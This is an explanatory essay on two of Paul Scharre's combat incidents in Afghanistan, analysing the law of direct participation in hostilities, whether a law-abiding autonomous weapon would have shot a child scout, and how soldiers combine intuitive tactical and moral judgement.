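# Military and moral judgement in combat, and what autonomous weapons would have to replicate

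## What happened on the two patrols, and what did the soldiers have to decide?

Soldiers in combat have to decide whom to shoot, often within minutes and on poor evidence. This takes both military and moral judgement. Military judgement means working out what is happening, who is a threat, what options exist and how each would affect the mission and the unit. For a small patrol, this is usually called tactical judgement. Moral judgement means deciding what one ought to do, given the facts as one sees them, and it can lead a soldier to do less than the law permits. Engineers can now build weapons that pick their own targets, so soldiers, lawyers and philosophers are asking what such a weapon would need in order to judge as well as a person does, and how well people judge.

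People design, build and send out an autonomous weapon, but it then searches for targets and attacks the ones its programming selects without further human action, as the military analyst Paul Scharre explained in CFR's *Robots That Kill*, a January 2020 podcast episode from the Council on Foreign Relations. Most military drones do not fit this definition, because a person flies them by remote control and decides when to fire. The Israeli Harpy does fit, because it can circle over a wide area for up to two and a half hours looking for enemy radars and destroy one without human approval. People are harder to classify as targets than radars, which can be identified by their signals, and the two incidents that Scharre has repeatedly described in this debate both involve people.

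He served several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan with the US Army Rangers, a special operations force, and led a reconnaissance team. Later, at the Pentagon, he headed the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons.

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Its most basic rule, distinction, allows soldiers to aim attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Soldiers also may not attack anyone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through capture, surrender, wounds or sickness. Scharre described these rules in the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), and noted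 that states negotiating at the United Nations agree that the same law applies to autonomous weapons. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Soldiers must also follow rules of engagement, their own military's orders on when they may use force, which are often stricter than the law.

### The girl with two goats

In the spring of 2004, Scharre was on a sniper team on the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan, watching routes that the Army thought Taliban fighters were using to cross. In *Army of None*, his 2018 book on autonomous weapons, Scharre describes climbing all night with 120-pound packs and settling at first light behind a rock outcropping, the best cover the men could find. The outcropping was too shallow, and as the village below woke up, a farmer saw their heads above the rocks. The team stayed anyway and kept counting movement on the valley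 road. In Freethink's *Should war robots have "license to kill?"*, an article and interview about autonomous weapons, Scharre says the men expected fighters to come for them next and were ready for that.

A girl of five or six came first, with two goats behind her. She walked a long, slow loop around the team and kept glancing at the men, who watched her. They heard chirping and took it for her whistling to the goats. Then she left.

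Taliban fighters arrived soon afterwards. They moved up a draw, a fold in the mountainside, thinking it hid them, but the Rangers saw them first. Some of the fighters died in the firefight and the others ran. The noise carried across the valley and brought out the whole village. A crowd gathered below the position, and it did not look friendly. Scharre writes that the team could not have held everyone off if the crowd had rushed them, and he expected the Taliban to return in larger numbers. His squad leader told him to radio for extraction. The day's mission was over, and the team planned to move to a better position that night.

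As the girl circled them, the men could see a small child who was herding goats unconvincingly and was interested in the patrol, which was enough to make them strongly suspicious. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, a New York ethics institute, in May 2018, Scharre said it was "pretty clear that she was out to check us out." The team realised only later that the chirp had come from a radio. Scharre writes in the book that she was reporting their position all the while, but he is writing with hindsight and does not explain how the men worked this out.

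Retellings tend to leave this out. In Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, a report of a lecture Scharre gave in 2019, the team "soon" realises that the child is passing on their location by radio. In Burt's (2018) review of the book for the group Drone Wars UK, the soldiers understand what the radio is for while she is still walking round them, and they withdraw, without a firefight, because killing her would be wrong. In Scharre's own account, the team withdrew because of a gun battle and a hostile crowd, some time after the girl had gone home.

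Scharre's team worked out only afterwards that the girl had been reporting its position. At the time, the men had seen a child behaving oddly and heard a noise that they misread. If they had heard her calling in their position, they would have had direct evidence that she was helping the enemy at that moment. Scharre's claim that shooting her would have been legal therefore relies on facts the men pieced together later. Even on those facts, whether he is right depends on what counts as direct participation in hostilities. It is also uncertain how much her report changed. The farmer had already spotted the team, and Scharre said in the Carnegie talk that the village plainly knew it was there. The fighters might have come without her report, though perhaps with a poorer idea of where to go.

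His claim about what a machine would have done has also shifted a little. In the book, he wrote that a robot would have attacked the girl if it had been programmed "to kill lawful enemy combatants." In the Carnegie talk, and again to Freethink, he said that a machine programmed to comply with the laws of war would have killed her. The book's wording is more defensible because IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, so a machine that did not fire would also have complied.

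Back in their safe house, the men discussed what they would do differently. The book mainly notes that nobody recited the law or appealed to a principle or to empathy, and that the idea of shooting a child did not come up. The Carnegie talk adds that if they met another civilian on a mountaintop, the men thought they might seize and search that person for a radio. Finding one would mean that the enemy already had their position. If they found none, they might have a couple of hours before the civilian could walk back to the village and tell someone, and they could plan around that.

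The men were discussing a practical failure. They had not known whether the child could report them immediately, and they looked for a way to find out next time that stopped well short of killing. None of them mentioned shooting her, which is harder to interpret because people leave things unsaid for many reasons. Scharre thinks everyone already knew it would have been wrong, and later in the book he writes, "We just felt it."

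### The man on the mountain

Scharre gives no date for the other patrol. He and two fellow Rangers, Nick and Johnny, were on a long-range scouting trip to look for Taliban encampments, far from the rest of the reconnaissance team. The three stopped to rest at the furthest point of their route, on a rocky summit above a narrow valley. There was one small hamlet in the distance, and the nearest city was a day's drive away. The only other people in the area, he writes, were goatherds, woodcutters and foreign fighters crossing from Pakistan.

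A man in his late teens or early twenties was walking along a spur towards them with a few goats. Scharre watched him through binoculars, and the three discussed whether he was a scout or a local herder. Nick and Johnny were not worried. The man kept coming, passed below the summit and dropped out of sight.

After a few minutes Scharre began to wonder where the man had gone. He still thought the man was probably a herder who didn't know the Rangers were there. But the rocks would let anyone get very close unseen, and insurgents posing as civilians had ambushed other small patrols by walking up and pulling a weapon from under a coat. A man who tried that probably couldn't kill all three of them, but he might kill one. Scharre told the others he was going to look over the next rock, and they agreed as long as he stayed in view.

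Scharre found the man through a crack in the rocks, about 75 metres away, crouching with his back turned. He looked for a weapon through the scope of his sniper rifle. Afghans in the area often carried rifles for protection, so a rifle alone would not have proved much, but one hidden under a cloak would have been a bad sign. The man seemed to have something in his hands, but his body blocked the view. Then the wind shifted and Scharre heard him talking. Scharre could see nobody else, but the rocks blocked his view on both sides. The man might have had companions just out of sight, or he might have been speaking into a radio, which would have been more incriminating than a rifle because goatherds there did not generally carry radios.

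Scharre moved to a spot where he could see better and, if necessary, shoot. He worked out the range, the wind and the steep downward angle, and decided where he would have to aim. He kept watching, but nobody else appeared. The man fell silent for a while and then started again, and this time Scharre, who spoke no Pashto, realized that the man was singing, to his goats or to himself. That made it unlikely that he was reporting a position over a radio, so Scharre relaxed. He watched a little longer in case he had missed something, then went back to the others without the man ever knowing he had been there.

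Later tellings keep this outline but vary the details. In the CFR episode, the man sits on the edge of a cliff looking out over the valley, rather than crouching among rocks as in the book, and begins to sing after a couple of minutes. The latest version is in Scharre's interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded on 23 and 24 October 2025. He describes the decision there as "Do I shoot this man?", a phrase that isn't in the book. He says he would have fired if he had seen a weapon or other fighters and had judged the man to be an enemy combatant.

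Two of the changes affect how one understands the case. In the podcast, Scharre says his team had already encountered someone who seemed to be herding goats but was reporting on the team by radio. He does not say who it was, but the description fits the girl. If it was her, then her patrol came first, which helps to explain why he took a man with goats so seriously. The book says only that he had long since learned that spotters used herding as cover. The other change is that neither the CFR episode nor the podcast mentions that Nick and Johnny were unconcerned. In the book, three trained men saw the same distant figure, and two of them saw no reason to get up. Only Scharre went to look and got as far as planning a shot.

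Nothing that happened afterwards established who the man on the mountain was, and nobody searched or questioned him. In the girl's case, the soldiers later learned about her radio, and the fighters who arrived after her had plainly been told where to go. Scharre writes that the man was clearly innocent and that he has no doubt about his own decision. It is hard to disagree, but his evidence was what he saw through a rifle scope and a song in a language he did not speak.

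Both cases rest on the memory of one participant, Scharre. The book came out fourteen years after the girl's patrol and the podcast more than twenty-one years after it, and in these tellings he never compares his recollection with those of Nick, Johnny or the squad leader. He also tells the stories to make a point about machines, which gives him some reason to keep the details that support it. This doesn't make the stories doubtful, and they illustrate well what a soldier may have to work out, but they provide no evidence of how often soldiers get it right.

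### Four questions in one decision

On both patrols the soldiers had to answer four questions: what the person was doing, what the law allowed, what served the mission, and what was right. These are easy to confuse because they all bear on one decision, whether to fire. Scharre distinguished some of them in the CFR episode. He said that whether someone is holding a rifle or a rake has a correct answer, and that a machine might one day give it more reliably than a person. But a man with a rifle may be on the soldier's own side, or a civilian guarding his land. Even if he is an enemy, shooting him might be a bad idea because it could give away the unit's position.

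If the man on the mountain was a herder, the rule of distinction forbade shooting him, the patrol had nothing to gain by it, and it would have been a terrible wrong. If he was an insurgent creeping up on three tired men, the law permitted shooting him, it would have made the patrol safer, and Scharre would have had a strong moral case for protecting Nick and Johnny. The legal, military and moral answers all depended on what the man was doing. Scharre could not see that, but the singing he then heard settled the matter.

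The facts mattered much less in the girl's case. The men had a fair idea of what she was doing at the time, and they later learned that she was doing it more effectively than they had supposed. This strengthened the case for treating her as a lawful target, but they still thought that shooting her would have been wrong. In the book, Scharre presents the incident as one that called for moral judgement. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he draws a different lesson from the goatherd, about relying on a broad sense of context. That distinction seems right, but it does not mean that the men found the moral question about the girl difficult. Scharre says that war does force awful choices on soldiers and that this was not one of them. Her case was a matter of moral judgement because morality ruled out something that, on his view of the law, the men were free to do.

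It is unclear whether killing the girl would have helped the mission. It would not have restored the team's secrecy, since the farmer had seen the men before she set out. A rifle shot would also have carried across the valley, and gunfire later emptied the village and ended the mission. But a lookout who could tell the fighters exactly where the team lay was a real danger. Scharre does not weigh these points, and by his account neither did the team. If shooting her was poor tactics as well as wrong, a purely tactical thinker might also have let her go. The Rangers would have faced a harder test of moral judgement if killing her would plainly have saved the patrol.

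Scharre also faced a moral decision about the goatherd in the minutes before the song. He had to decide how sure he needed to be before he fired, and how much risk to accept for himself, Nick and Johnny while he waited to find out. With a better view of the man's hands, he would have known more about the man, but he would still have had to judge how much doubt was too much. He writes that this moment comes back to him more than any other from his four tours, sometimes in the middle of the night. He thinks this is because, for a short time before he knew the truth, he held the man's life in his hands.

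## Would it have been lawful to shoot the girl?

Scharre claims that the law allowed the men to kill the girl, but that killing her would have been wrong. Hardly anyone will dispute the moral claim. The legal claim depends on the radio, which the men recognised too late, and on points of law that are still in dispute.

Both 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions protect civilians from attack "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. The first Protocol does not bind the United States, but the rule is also customary law and appears in American military manuals.

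No treaty defines a "direct part". The most detailed attempt to define it is *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, usually known as the Interpretive Guidance, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published in 2009. Nils Melzer, an ICRC legal adviser, wrote it after several years of meetings with outside experts. Its recommendations are not legally binding. Military lawyers reject parts of it, but at least some accept its three central criteria.

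### A civilian, not a combatant

Scharre writes that the laws of war set no age for combatants and that a person's behaviour determines whether they are one. In the strict sense, combatants are mainly members of a state's armed forces. They have a legal right to fight, so an enemy that captures them cannot prosecute them for fighting lawfully. In return, the enemy may attack them at almost any time. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* (2015) gives the examples of combatants sleeping or queueing for a meal.

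Lawyers generally classify the war in Afghanistan in 2004 as a conflict between governments and an insurgency. Birhane (2021) points out that combatant status does not exist in that kind of conflict. The ICRC therefore looks at what a person does for the insurgents. Someone whose continuous function is to fight loses protection from attack for as long as that function lasts. Everyone else remains a civilian, and soldiers may attack a civilian only during a specific act of participation in the fighting.

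If the girl had been a combatant, the Rangers could lawfully have shot her in her bed that night. As a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities, she was a lawful target at most during her errand.

American usage gives Scharre some excuse. In the U.S. Army's *FM 6-27* (2019), a field manual on the law of war, "civilian" mostly excludes "unprivileged belligerents", people who take part in hostilities without the legal right to do so. The manual also allows soldiers to treat someone as part of an armed group if they work as part of it, even if they never formally joined. But one walk around one patrol is weak evidence that a child of five or six belonged to the Taliban even in that loose sense. The Army reserves the phrase "direct part in hostilities" for conduct that makes civilians lose their protection from attack, and that phrase fits her better.

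### Applying the three criteria

An act has to meet all three of the ICRC's criteria to count as direct participation:

- **Threshold of harm:** the act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that have protection from attack.
- **Direct causation:** the harm must follow directly from the act, or from a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part.
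- **Belligerent nexus:** the specific design of the act must be to cause that harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

If the girl was radioing the team's position to fighters, she met the first criterion easily. The ICRC lists transmitting tactical targeting information among its examples, and its experts discussed a very similar case, in which a woman kept peeking into a building where troops had taken cover to show the attackers where they were. The harm need only be likely, so it makes little difference that the farmer had spotted the team before the girl set out. Michael Schmitt and William Biggerstaff reasoned similarly in *Are Civilians Reporting With Cell Phones Directly Participating in Hostilities?* (2022), a post on Articles of War, West Point's law-of-war blog, about ePPO, an app with which Ukrainians report incoming missiles and drones by pointing a phone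 and pressing a button. They thought a report would meet the criterion even if the air defence crews already knew about the missile.

Causation leaves more room for argument. The ICRC requires the harm to follow in one causal step, which excludes people who make weapons or cook for fighters. A scout who wounds no one still takes a direct part if her report is an integral part of a concrete operation that causes the harm. One of several lookouts at an ambush takes a direct part even if the ambush would have worked without him. The girl's case therefore depends on whether an attack was already being prepared. If the fighters were preparing one and used her reports to find the team, she was part of it. If she told someone in the village that there were strangers on the hill, and fighters heard about it and decided to come, her contribution was more remote. The fighters arrived soon after she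 left, which favours the first reading without proving it. A longer gap would not have ruled out direct participation, since the ICRC includes even loading bombs onto an aircraft for an attack the next day.

The link is tighter with ePPO, because in its first reported use in combat the defenders targeted a missile a few seconds after receiving the data. Lawyers still disagree about whether civilians who report by phone participate directly in hostilities. A post on the legal site Practice Source discusses e-Enemy, a Ukrainian chatbot that takes reports of troop movements as well as missiles, and concludes that its users do so only in exceptional cases. A soldier who accepted that view would need to know a lot about what the girl's message was for.

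The third criterion, belligerent nexus, concerns the purpose of the act, which the ICRC separates from the state of mind of the person doing it. The girl's age therefore doesn't count under this criterion, even though a child of five may have little idea what a war is or what her report will lead to. Almost all the ICRC's experts agreed that soldiers cannot reliably work out a civilian's motives during an operation. Children too young for lawful recruitment and civilians forced to take part may therefore lose their protection.

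The ICRC makes an exception for people who are totally unaware of their role, such as a driver who does not know he is carrying a remote-controlled bomb. If an adult had hidden a transmitting radio in the girl's clothes and sent her up the hill with the goats, she would have kept her protection. Scharre mentions a chirp but no voice, so his account doesn't quite rule this out. But her slow circle and frequent glances suggest that she knew she was supposed to be watching the men. If Scharre is right about what she was doing, she was probably taking a direct part in hostilities.

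### What the men knew, and when

The men would have had to decide based on what they knew at the time. The Army's manual includes the Rendulic rule, from a war crimes trial after the Second World War. Under this rule, commanders must assess necessity on the information available to them, and nobody may judge them on what comes to light afterwards. The rule usually helps soldiers who have made an honest mistake, but it also means the Rangers could hardly have justified a shot by citing a radio whose sound they had mistaken for whistling.

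Without the radio, the evidence against the girl was that she herded goats unconvincingly and kept looking at the men. A curious child might behave the same way around armed strangers. She could still have been participating in an attack, because the ICRC treats gathering intelligence for a specific attack as participation in it, whether or not the scout can transmit the information on the spot. The men were expecting fighters, but to shoot her lawfully they would have needed grounds to believe that an attack was coming and that she was helping with it.

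The ICRC says soldiers must do everything feasible to find out whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities and, if doubt remains, must presume that she is not. The first Additional Protocol speaks only of doubt about whether a person is a civilian, and nobody on the mountain doubted that the girl was one. The ICRC applies the presumption to doubt about conduct as well, and its experts agreed. In its view, soldiers need as much certainty as they can reasonably get, given their intelligence, the urgency of the situation and the harm that a mistake would do to them or to civilians, but not the certainty of a criminal trial. The doubt should have protected the girl, because wrongly holding fire risked an attack that the Rangers already expected and were ready to meet, while wrongly firing would kill a child who was minding her goats.

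American policy was less clear about this in 2004. Articles of War's *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (2023) describes the Defense Department's longstanding position that the law required no presumption of civilian status. The department reversed that position in July 2023. The revised manual, as quoted in Articles of War's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual*, allows soldiers to attack such a person only if the available information, "evaluated in good faith", indicates direct participation. A military lawyer might therefore have given the Rangers more latitude than they would get today, but even before the change, the Army's manual required soldiers to use reasonable care in telling lawful targets from unlawful ones.

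Recognising the radio would have removed much of the doubt, because goatherds in that area did not generally carry one. A device is much weaker evidence where everybody owns one. *Smart Tactics or Risky Behaviour* (Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, 2023) quotes a soldier's account from the war in Ukraine: "If someone had a phone – we were allowed to shoot them." It also mentions the cynical reading that Russian authorities planted the story. If soldiers did have such an order, it would have made nearly every adult they met a target, whatever that person was using the phone for.

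The girl's loss of protection was also temporary. The ICRC says that participation can include the journey back from a hostile act, and that it ends once the person has separated from the operation, for instance by putting the equipment away and resuming other activities. On that view, she might have remained a lawful target for part of the walk home. Schmitt and Biggerstaff say that an observer's participation ends when the observer has finished reporting and is no longer looking for anything to report.

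The ICRC accepts a "revolving door", in which civilians who repeatedly take part in hostilities regain their protection after each act, because soldiers cannot reliably predict what a civilian will do next. Schmitt and Biggerstaff consider this unworkable and would let soldiers attack a habitual participant between acts until he or she has clearly given up taking part. Nothing in Scharre's account suggests that the girl had made a habit of scouting, so she would probably have regained her protection under either view.

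Scharre's statement that it "would have been legal to kill the girl" is therefore sound for a soldier who recognised the radio while she was using it, but doubtful for the soldiers who were there.

### Why the law sets no minimum age

Scharre's position on age is better supported. *Do Child Soldiers Remain Civilians?* (Nicholson, 2016) sets out the traditional view that the ban on recruiting children under fifteen has no bearing on whether an enemy may target them. *Targeting Child Soldiers* (Pack, 2016) surveyed international law and also found that children who take part in hostilities may be targets. The ban binds the people who recruit, whereas the rule on targeting responds to danger. The ICRC describes loss of protection as a consequence of military necessity rather than a penalty for wrongdoing. A child can be as dangerous as an adult, and a text published by the Royal Society of Canada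 says that a 14-year-old boy reportedly shot the first American soldier killed in Afghanistan.

Nicholson thinks the question is less clear-cut than most experts assume. Frédéric Mégret, whose argument CRIN's *Targeting Child Soldiers* summarises, starts from the fact that recruiting these children is a war crime. He suggests that a force which then attacks them may not be entirely blameless, especially if they are not fighting at the time. His argument is strongest for children who belong to an armed group, because the ordinary rule allows an enemy to attack members even when they are resting. It is weaker for a child who is committing a hostile act.

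Provost and Wijenayake argue in *Collateral kids* that commanders should give harm to a child more weight than harm to an adult when judging proportionality. This would protect a child standing near a target, but it would not have protected the girl if she was the target, because harm to people taking a direct part in hostilities is not counted in the proportionality calculation.

### Did they have to try something short of killing?

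Even if the girl was a lawful target, the men may not have been free to kill her. In the most disputed part of the Guidance, the ICRC argues that soldiers may use no more force against a lawful target than they actually need for a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances. One of its examples is an unarmed civilian in a restaurant using a radio or mobile phone to pass targeting information to an air force. That person is probably taking a direct part in hostilities. But if the opposing side firmly controls the area, its forces may be able to arrest the civilian without extra risk to themselves or bystanders, and in that case they should not kill.

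Some of the experts held that soldiers may kill only where capture is impossible, while others insisted that the law of war contains no duty to capture rather than kill. The U.S. Army's manual supports the second view. According to the manual, military necessity does not require commanders to use the minimum force, because such a rule would prolong the fighting and increase suffering, and commanders may consider what will win the war quickly as well as immediate needs. The position of Israel's Supreme Court is closer to the first view. In a ruling that the ICRC cites, the court held that soldiers may not attack a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities if they can use a less harmful means, but it accepted that arrest is sometimes impossible or too dangerous.

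The two groups of experts disagreed less than this suggests. Nobody at the meetings claimed that soldiers must accept greater risks to save an enemy's life, or that they may kill when there is manifestly no military need to.

The Rangers did not control the area. They could have caught a small child easily enough, but they would have had to leave cover, and her family might have come looking for her. Even for the ICRC, those risks count against a duty to capture her. It is also unclear whether killing her would have helped the mission. If it would have gained the men nothing, both groups of experts would have called it unlawful. If it would have cut off a report that was guiding fighters to them, the American view would allow it, and the ICRC's answer would depend on how risky it was to capture her.

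Afterwards, the men considered seizing and searching the next civilian who came across them. That is legally much easier to justify than shooting. The Army's manual allows soldiers to search civilians or detain them temporarily when military necessity justifies it, whether or not they have taken part in hostilities. The men could have searched the girl on suspicion alone, and they would have learned whether she had a radio.

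Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law. The ICRC notes that they may, for political or operational reasons, forbid lethal force against people who are taking a direct part in hostilities. Scharre does not mention his team's rules when he tells the girl's story, so they may have forbidden shooting her even if the law allowed it.

There was little specific guidance on children at the time. The US Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory had held a seminar on child soldiers in 2002, but the first official military doctrine on the subject is said to be the one the Canadian Armed Forces adopted in 2017. René Provost's *L'attaque directe d'enfants-soldats en droit international humanitaire* (2018) analyses that doctrine and observes that armed forces had to improvise because the law barely addressed attacking children. Provost later advised Colombia's defence ministry on attacks against children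 whom armed groups had illegally recruited, and that work is the basis of a paper announced in the European University Institute's *Neither War Machines Nor Mere Victims* (2024). Work of this kind mostly concerns children who have joined an armed group, so it is less directly helpful for a child who walks out of a village with two goats.

### Would a law-abiding machine have killed her?

Even if the girl was a lawful target, Scharre is wrong to infer that a law-abiding machine would have killed her, because the law permits such attacks but does not require them. The ICRC writes that a person's lack of protection is not the same as "a legal entitlement to kill" that person without further thought. The U.S. Department of Defense also uses permissive language, describing its personnel as "authorized" to attack members of an armed group that officials have declared hostile. Any duty soldiers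 have to attack comes from their orders.

The mistake is to confuse the rule of distinction with its converse. Distinction requires a weapon to attack only lawful targets, whereas Scharre's machine attacks every lawful target. A weapon that never fired would comply with distinction but would break the converse rule whenever it encountered an enemy soldier.

Suppose an autonomous weapon had been in the Rangers' place, with orders to attack every lawful target. If it had detected the girl's transmissions and classified them correctly, it would have shot her, unless it also had to apply the ICRC's view of necessity. If it had misheard the chirp as the men did, and had given her the benefit of the doubt, it would have let her go. She would therefore have been in more danger from a weapon that understood what she was doing than from one that did not.

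The ICRC's restraint might also require more of a machine than of the Rangers. Soldiers need not run extra risks to capture an armed enemy, but a robot on its own could wait or move closer without risking a soldier's life. If it was guarding other soldiers, the risk to them would still count. A weapon that can only shoot could not seize or search the girl, so its designers would have ruled out those lesser options in advance.

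Now suppose instead that the weapon was programmed never to attack an unlawful target. This is closer to what legal compliance means, but what happened to the girl would depend on the weapon's other instructions. She would have been safe if its task was to watch the road and fire only at armed men. But if its task was to use any lawful means to stop people from giving away the patrol's position, it might have killed her, as the first weapon would have.

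The people who choose that task have legal duties of their own. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a defence of autonomous weapons, argues that distinction regulates how weapons are used rather than the weapons themselves, and that the same weapon may be lawful in one setting and unlawful in another. On this account, recognising a tank or a uniform is fairly simple, but recognising fighters who are hard to tell from civilians is more difficult. A commander who sent either weapon to a hillside above an Afghan village would have to expect herders and children there and limit the weapon accordingly.

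So Scharre is wrong that a machine would have killed the girl simply because it obeyed the law, but a narrower version of his point holds. If she was a lawful target and no less harmful option was feasible, the Rangers' reason for sparing her did not come from the rules of targeting. In that case, the law alone would not have stopped a machine from shooting her, and whether it fired would have depended on its other instructions. Those might have included a rule against shooting children, but only if somebody had decided to add it.

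## How do soldiers combine tactical and moral reasoning?

Scharre's team spared the girl without citing the law or appealing to a principle; he says they "just felt" it. Psychologists who study experienced people under pressure find that they make many decisions in roughly this way, acting on a sense of the situation without listing their options. That research explains fairly well how the Rangers assessed a hillside, but is less helpful in explaining how they knew that they must not shoot a child.

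### Deciding by recognition

In 1985 the US Army paid for a study of the commanders who direct firefighters at a burning building and, like soldiers, make dangerous decisions quickly. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 firefighters, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about one difficult incident each. They examined 156 points at which the commander could have acted differently. They had expected commanders to compare at least two options, but found signs of this at fewer than 12% of those points. At more than 80%, the commander recognised a familiar kind of fire and responded in the usual way.

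Gary Klein turned these findings into the recognition-primed decision model. *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997) describes three versions of it. In the simplest, a person sizes up the situation, at once knows what to expect next, which cues matter, which goals are reasonable and what the usual response is, and then carries out that response. In the second, the situation is unclear or something unexpected happens, so he tries to build a story that accounts for the evidence. If two stories compete, he asks which is more plausible. In the third, he understands the situation but checks his response by imagining himself carrying it out. If he foresees a problem, he tries to fix it, and if he cannot, he considers the next most typical response. He stops at the first option that works, which may not be the best one.

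Scharre's pursuit of the goatherd resembles the second version. When the man failed to reappear, Scharre considered two explanations, that he was a herder or that he was a scout, while Nick and Johnny were content with the first. Scharre looked for evidence of which was true, and when he planned a shot, he was rehearsing a response in case the man was a scout.

Later studies mostly support the model. Klein reports that it accounted for 50% to 95% of experienced people's decisions in several fields, including leading tank platoons and fighting wildland fires. Officers on US Navy cruisers compared options less than 5% of the time when dealing with possible air attacks. In a more direct test of whether first ideas are good, 16 skilled chess players thought aloud about four positions each. Of the 64 moves they thought of first, 41 were moves that grandmasters had judged worth playing, although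 the grandmasters had judged only about one in six of the legal moves worth playing.

Most of the evidence outside chess comes from people's recollections of their own thinking. The fire commanders rarely saw themselves as choosing between options, so the interviewers had to infer what the alternatives had been. To guard against confirmation bias, the interviewers asked first about deliberate comparison and turned to other explanations only when that failed. Klein was also assessing his own model, and doing so for the Army, which had funded it.

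Long before Klein, soldiers used the term *coup d'oeil* for something similar, a commander's ability to take in a battlefield at a glance. *Unravelling the Mystery of Coup d'Oeil*, a monograph by Athens, a US Marine major, uses Klein's model to try to explain it. Marines have also argued about whether such intuition is a good thing. The Marine Corps Association's *Response to ‘Improving Marine Commanders’ Intuitive Decisionmaking Skills’* rejects two other writers' claim that intuition has probably caused more needless casualties than any other mental trait. It argues that nobody has evidence for this, or for the idea that slower analysis more reliably produces good decisions.

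In 2009 Klein wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition. They agreed that intuition is skilled only where the surroundings offer reliable cues and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe this as the consensus among researchers. A person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether either condition holds. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and his hunches came true because he was infecting them.

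A fire commander who pulls his crew out of a building usually finds out whether the roof fell in, and so whether he was right. Scharre never found out who the man on the mountain was, so even a correct guess taught him little about how to judge such cases. Soldiers get even less feedback on moral questions, because no later event shows a soldier that he was right to spare a child.

Klein thinks people do better to compare options than to rely on recognition when they have plenty of time, must justify the choice to others, or have to settle a conflict between people with different priorities. A decision to kill someone often has to be justified to others, although in combat there may be no time to justify it beforehand. Officers also seem to believe in deliberate methods. In *Assessing Military Professionals’ Endorsement of Decision-Making Assumptions*, Mattingsdal (2026) surveyed 225 members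 of the Norwegian armed forces and found two loosely connected sets of beliefs, one about planning and the other about logic and evidence. But he asked what they thought made for good decisions, which may differ from how they decide.

### What the men may have felt

Klein's model offers a simple reason why nobody proposed shooting the girl. Experienced people first think of the typical response to what they recognise. With a small child, that is to keep an eye on her, and shooting was not a typical response to anything the men had recognised.

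This can't be the whole explanation, because shooting did not come up in the safe house afterwards either, when the men had time to think of new options. Klein's model also has no moral content of its own. Soldiers with different training and history might think first of shooting, and the model would describe their decision equally well.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that moral judgement usually begins with a quick feeling that something is right or wrong, and that people mostly look for reasons afterwards. In his best-known example, people hear about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using contraception, and come to no harm. Many say it was wrong, and still say so after each of their reasons fails. If Haidt is right, it is unsurprising that the Rangers cited no principle. But he was explaining where such judgements come from, and a feeling that arises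 this way might be mistaken.

Aristotle took the feeling more seriously. He called the ability to see what a particular situation requires *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom. It takes experience, which is why he thought a young person could be good at geometry without being wise. It also takes good character, because what someone notices depends partly on what he cares about. Virtue ethicists, who follow Aristotle, can say that the Rangers saw a child, and that this was enough for decent people not to shoot. The philosopher John McDowell added in the 1970s that, for a virtuous person, competing considerations are sometimes "silenced" rather than outweighed, so that they do not strike him as reasons at all. This describes the Rangers well, since shooting did not occur to them.

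It can be hard to tell wisdom from prejudice. A soldier who despises the local people may feel, just as confidently, that their lives matter little. One check is whether people can find good reasons for the feeling once they have time to look. The Rangers' feeling about the girl passes this check, whether or not they put the reasons into words. She was five or six and could hardly have understood what her errand might lead to, and the men had other ways to protect themselves.

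### The goatherd in numbers

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre describes weighing the decision while he watched the man on the mountain. A small calculation with invented numbers can show what there was to weigh, though nobody on the summit made such a calculation.

Suppose Scharre initially thought there was a 20% chance that the man was hostile, or odds of one to four. He then heard talking. A scout has someone to report to, so suppose that talking is twice as likely from a scout as from a herder. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, doubles the odds to two to four, or a 33% chance. Then Scharre realised that the man was singing. If singing is twenty times as likely from a herder as from a scout, the odds drop to one to forty, or about a 2% chance.

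This treats the talking and the singing as separate pieces of evidence, but they may not have been. If the man was singing from the start, Scharre misheard him and should have discarded the update based on talking. The singing alone would then lower his estimate from 20% to a little over 1%, which would not change what he should do.

How sure would he have had to be before he fired? Suppose that sparing a hostile man carries a 0.3 chance of losing one soldier, and that shooting him removes this risk. Count a soldier's life and a herder's life equally, and for the moment count a hostile man's death as no loss. If *p* is the chance that the man is hostile, the expected losses are:

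- **Holding fire:** 0.3 × *p* soldiers' lives.
- **Shooting:** 1 − *p* innocent lives.

Shooting costs less only if 0.3*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means that *p* must be above 1/1.3, or about 77%.

On these numbers, Scharre was never close to the point where shooting would have saved lives on balance. When the chance that the man was an insurgent was 33%, an average of 0.67 lives would have been lost by shooting and 0.10 by holding fire. To reach the break-even point of 77%, Scharre would have needed evidence nearly seven times as likely from an insurgent as from a herder. A rifle hidden under a cloak might have been enough, but one carried openly would not have been.

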